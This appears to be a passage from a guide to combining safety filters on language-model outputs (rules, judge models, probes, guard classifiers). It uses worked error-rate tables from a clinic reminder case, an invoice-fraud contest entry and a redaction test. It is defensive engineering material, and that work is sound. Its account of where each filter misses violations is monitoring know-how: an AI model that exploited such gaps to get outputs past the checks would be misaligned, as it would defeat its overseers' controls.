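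The error rates in a row don't show which filter is best, because each comes from a different task. A rule that misses nine in ten misplaced numbers may catch every message over 300 characters, which no guard classifier in the table could do reliably. It is more useful to compare the kinds of fault each filter can detect. The clinic's worst faults are wrong times and missing instructions, so it first needs a rule with access to the appointment book. A judge could then check for unsuitable tone and unsupported claims. A probe or a general guard classifier would add little, because a reminder is unlikely to contain the harms they detect.

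### Layering filters

Developers can combine filters in two ways that have opposite effects on the rates of false rejections and missed violations. They can hold back a text if any filter rejects it, or they can use a cascade with confirmation, which holds back a text only if the first filter flags it and the second also rejects it.

Suppose each of two filters catches 80% of faulty texts and wrongly rejects 2% of acceptable ones, and their errors are unrelated.

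| Arrangement | Faulty texts caught | Acceptable texts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One filter | 80% | 2% |
| Strictest verdict wins | 1 − 0.2² = 96% | 1 − 0.98² = 3.96% |
| Second filter has to confirm | 0.8² = 64% | 0.02² = 0.04% |

Anthropic's current system uses confirmation, which helps explain its low refusal rate. To avoid missing too much, the first filter in such a cascade has to be far more sensitive than the one in this example. This sensitivity is acceptable because a false alarm leads only to a second check. The DeepMind cascade saves computation by having the probe classify clear cases and sending only texts with scores between two thresholds to a language model. Moving the thresholds further apart sends more texts to the language model and uses more computation.

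A first stage that uses little compute does not always save time. In one of Chen's tests, the classifier based on word statistics settled 123 of 130 questions without passing them to Laya. But preparing the word statistics took about 39 ms, so the cascade took 42 ms on average, compared with 22 ms for Laya alone. The cascade did reduce the load on the specialized chip that ran Laya.

When the system applies the strictest verdict, the order of the checks affects how many of them run but not the outcome. If the clinic's rules reject 12% of drafts, running them before the judge saves 12% of the judge calls. Code checks and a judge also work better together than two judges do, because two judges tend to miss the same errors.

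#### The invoice test

The Fail-Safe Union that Handschuh and colleagues use to handle missing verdicts also layers filters in this way. For each payment, the rules and the model each give a verdict of release, hold or block, in order of increasing strictness. The system takes the stricter verdict, so neither source can relax the other's. If the rules would hold a payment because it is above a limit and the model would block it because the stated purpose looks like fraud, the system blocks it. The log records which source determined the verdict.

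One entry in the October 2026 programming contest applied the method to 500 invented invoices, 300 of which must not be paid. The model was Apertus v1.5 8B.

| Who decided | Forbidden invoices paid in the set of 500 | Forbidden invoices paid in a blind run |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 178 of 300 (59%) | 337 of 600 (56%) |
| Code checks alone | 89 of 300 (30%) | 174 of 600 (29%) |
| Strictest verdict of both | 0 of 300 | 29 of 600 (4.8%) |

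The combination held 7 of the 200 legitimate invoices, while the model alone held 2. Handschuh and colleagues took all these figures from the contestants' stored results without repeating the test.

The blind run is the better guide to performance on new invoices, because it took place before the contestants added further checks. Developers can reach zero more easily once they have seen which invoices get past the checks. Even for the set of 500, zero paid invoices out of 300 is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3%.

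Together, the model and the code checks missed 29 of the 600 invoices in the blind run. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed about 98 (600 × 0.56 × 0.29). Each tended to catch what the other missed, probably because code is good at comparing amounts and account numbers, while a model can detect a suspicious explanation. The judges in Zhou's study, by contrast, tended to make the same errors.

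Whether the extra holds are worthwhile depends on how common forbidden invoices are, and in the test they were the majority. Suppose instead that a company receives 10,000 invoices, of which 100 are forbidden. At the blind-run rates, the model alone would pay 56 of the forbidden invoices and the combination about 5. At the measured hold rates, the model alone would delay 99 legitimate invoices and the combination about 347. The combination would stop about 51 more forbidden payments but delay about 248 more legitimate ones, or about five for each payment stopped. That is worthwhile if someone can clear a held invoice in a few minutes, but not if suppliers wait for weeks.

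Another contest entry removed personal details from 300 invented documents. Rules found 38.7% of the 1,860 details and a model found 57.7%. A system that removes whatever either one finds must catch at least as many details as the model alone, but it also removes everything either one flags by mistake.

The clinic is well placed to reject a reminder if any check fails, because a patient whose reminder is wrongly rejected still gets a plainer text. It could run the length, restricted-term and appointment-book checks first, then ask a judge whether the reminder contains anything that the record does not support. The judge should be able to reject a reminder but never to approve one that failed the appointment-book check. Each time the clinic adds a check, it should measure how many more reminders are replaced by the template. Five checks that each wrongly reject 2% of acceptable reminders could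 together reject up to 10% of them.
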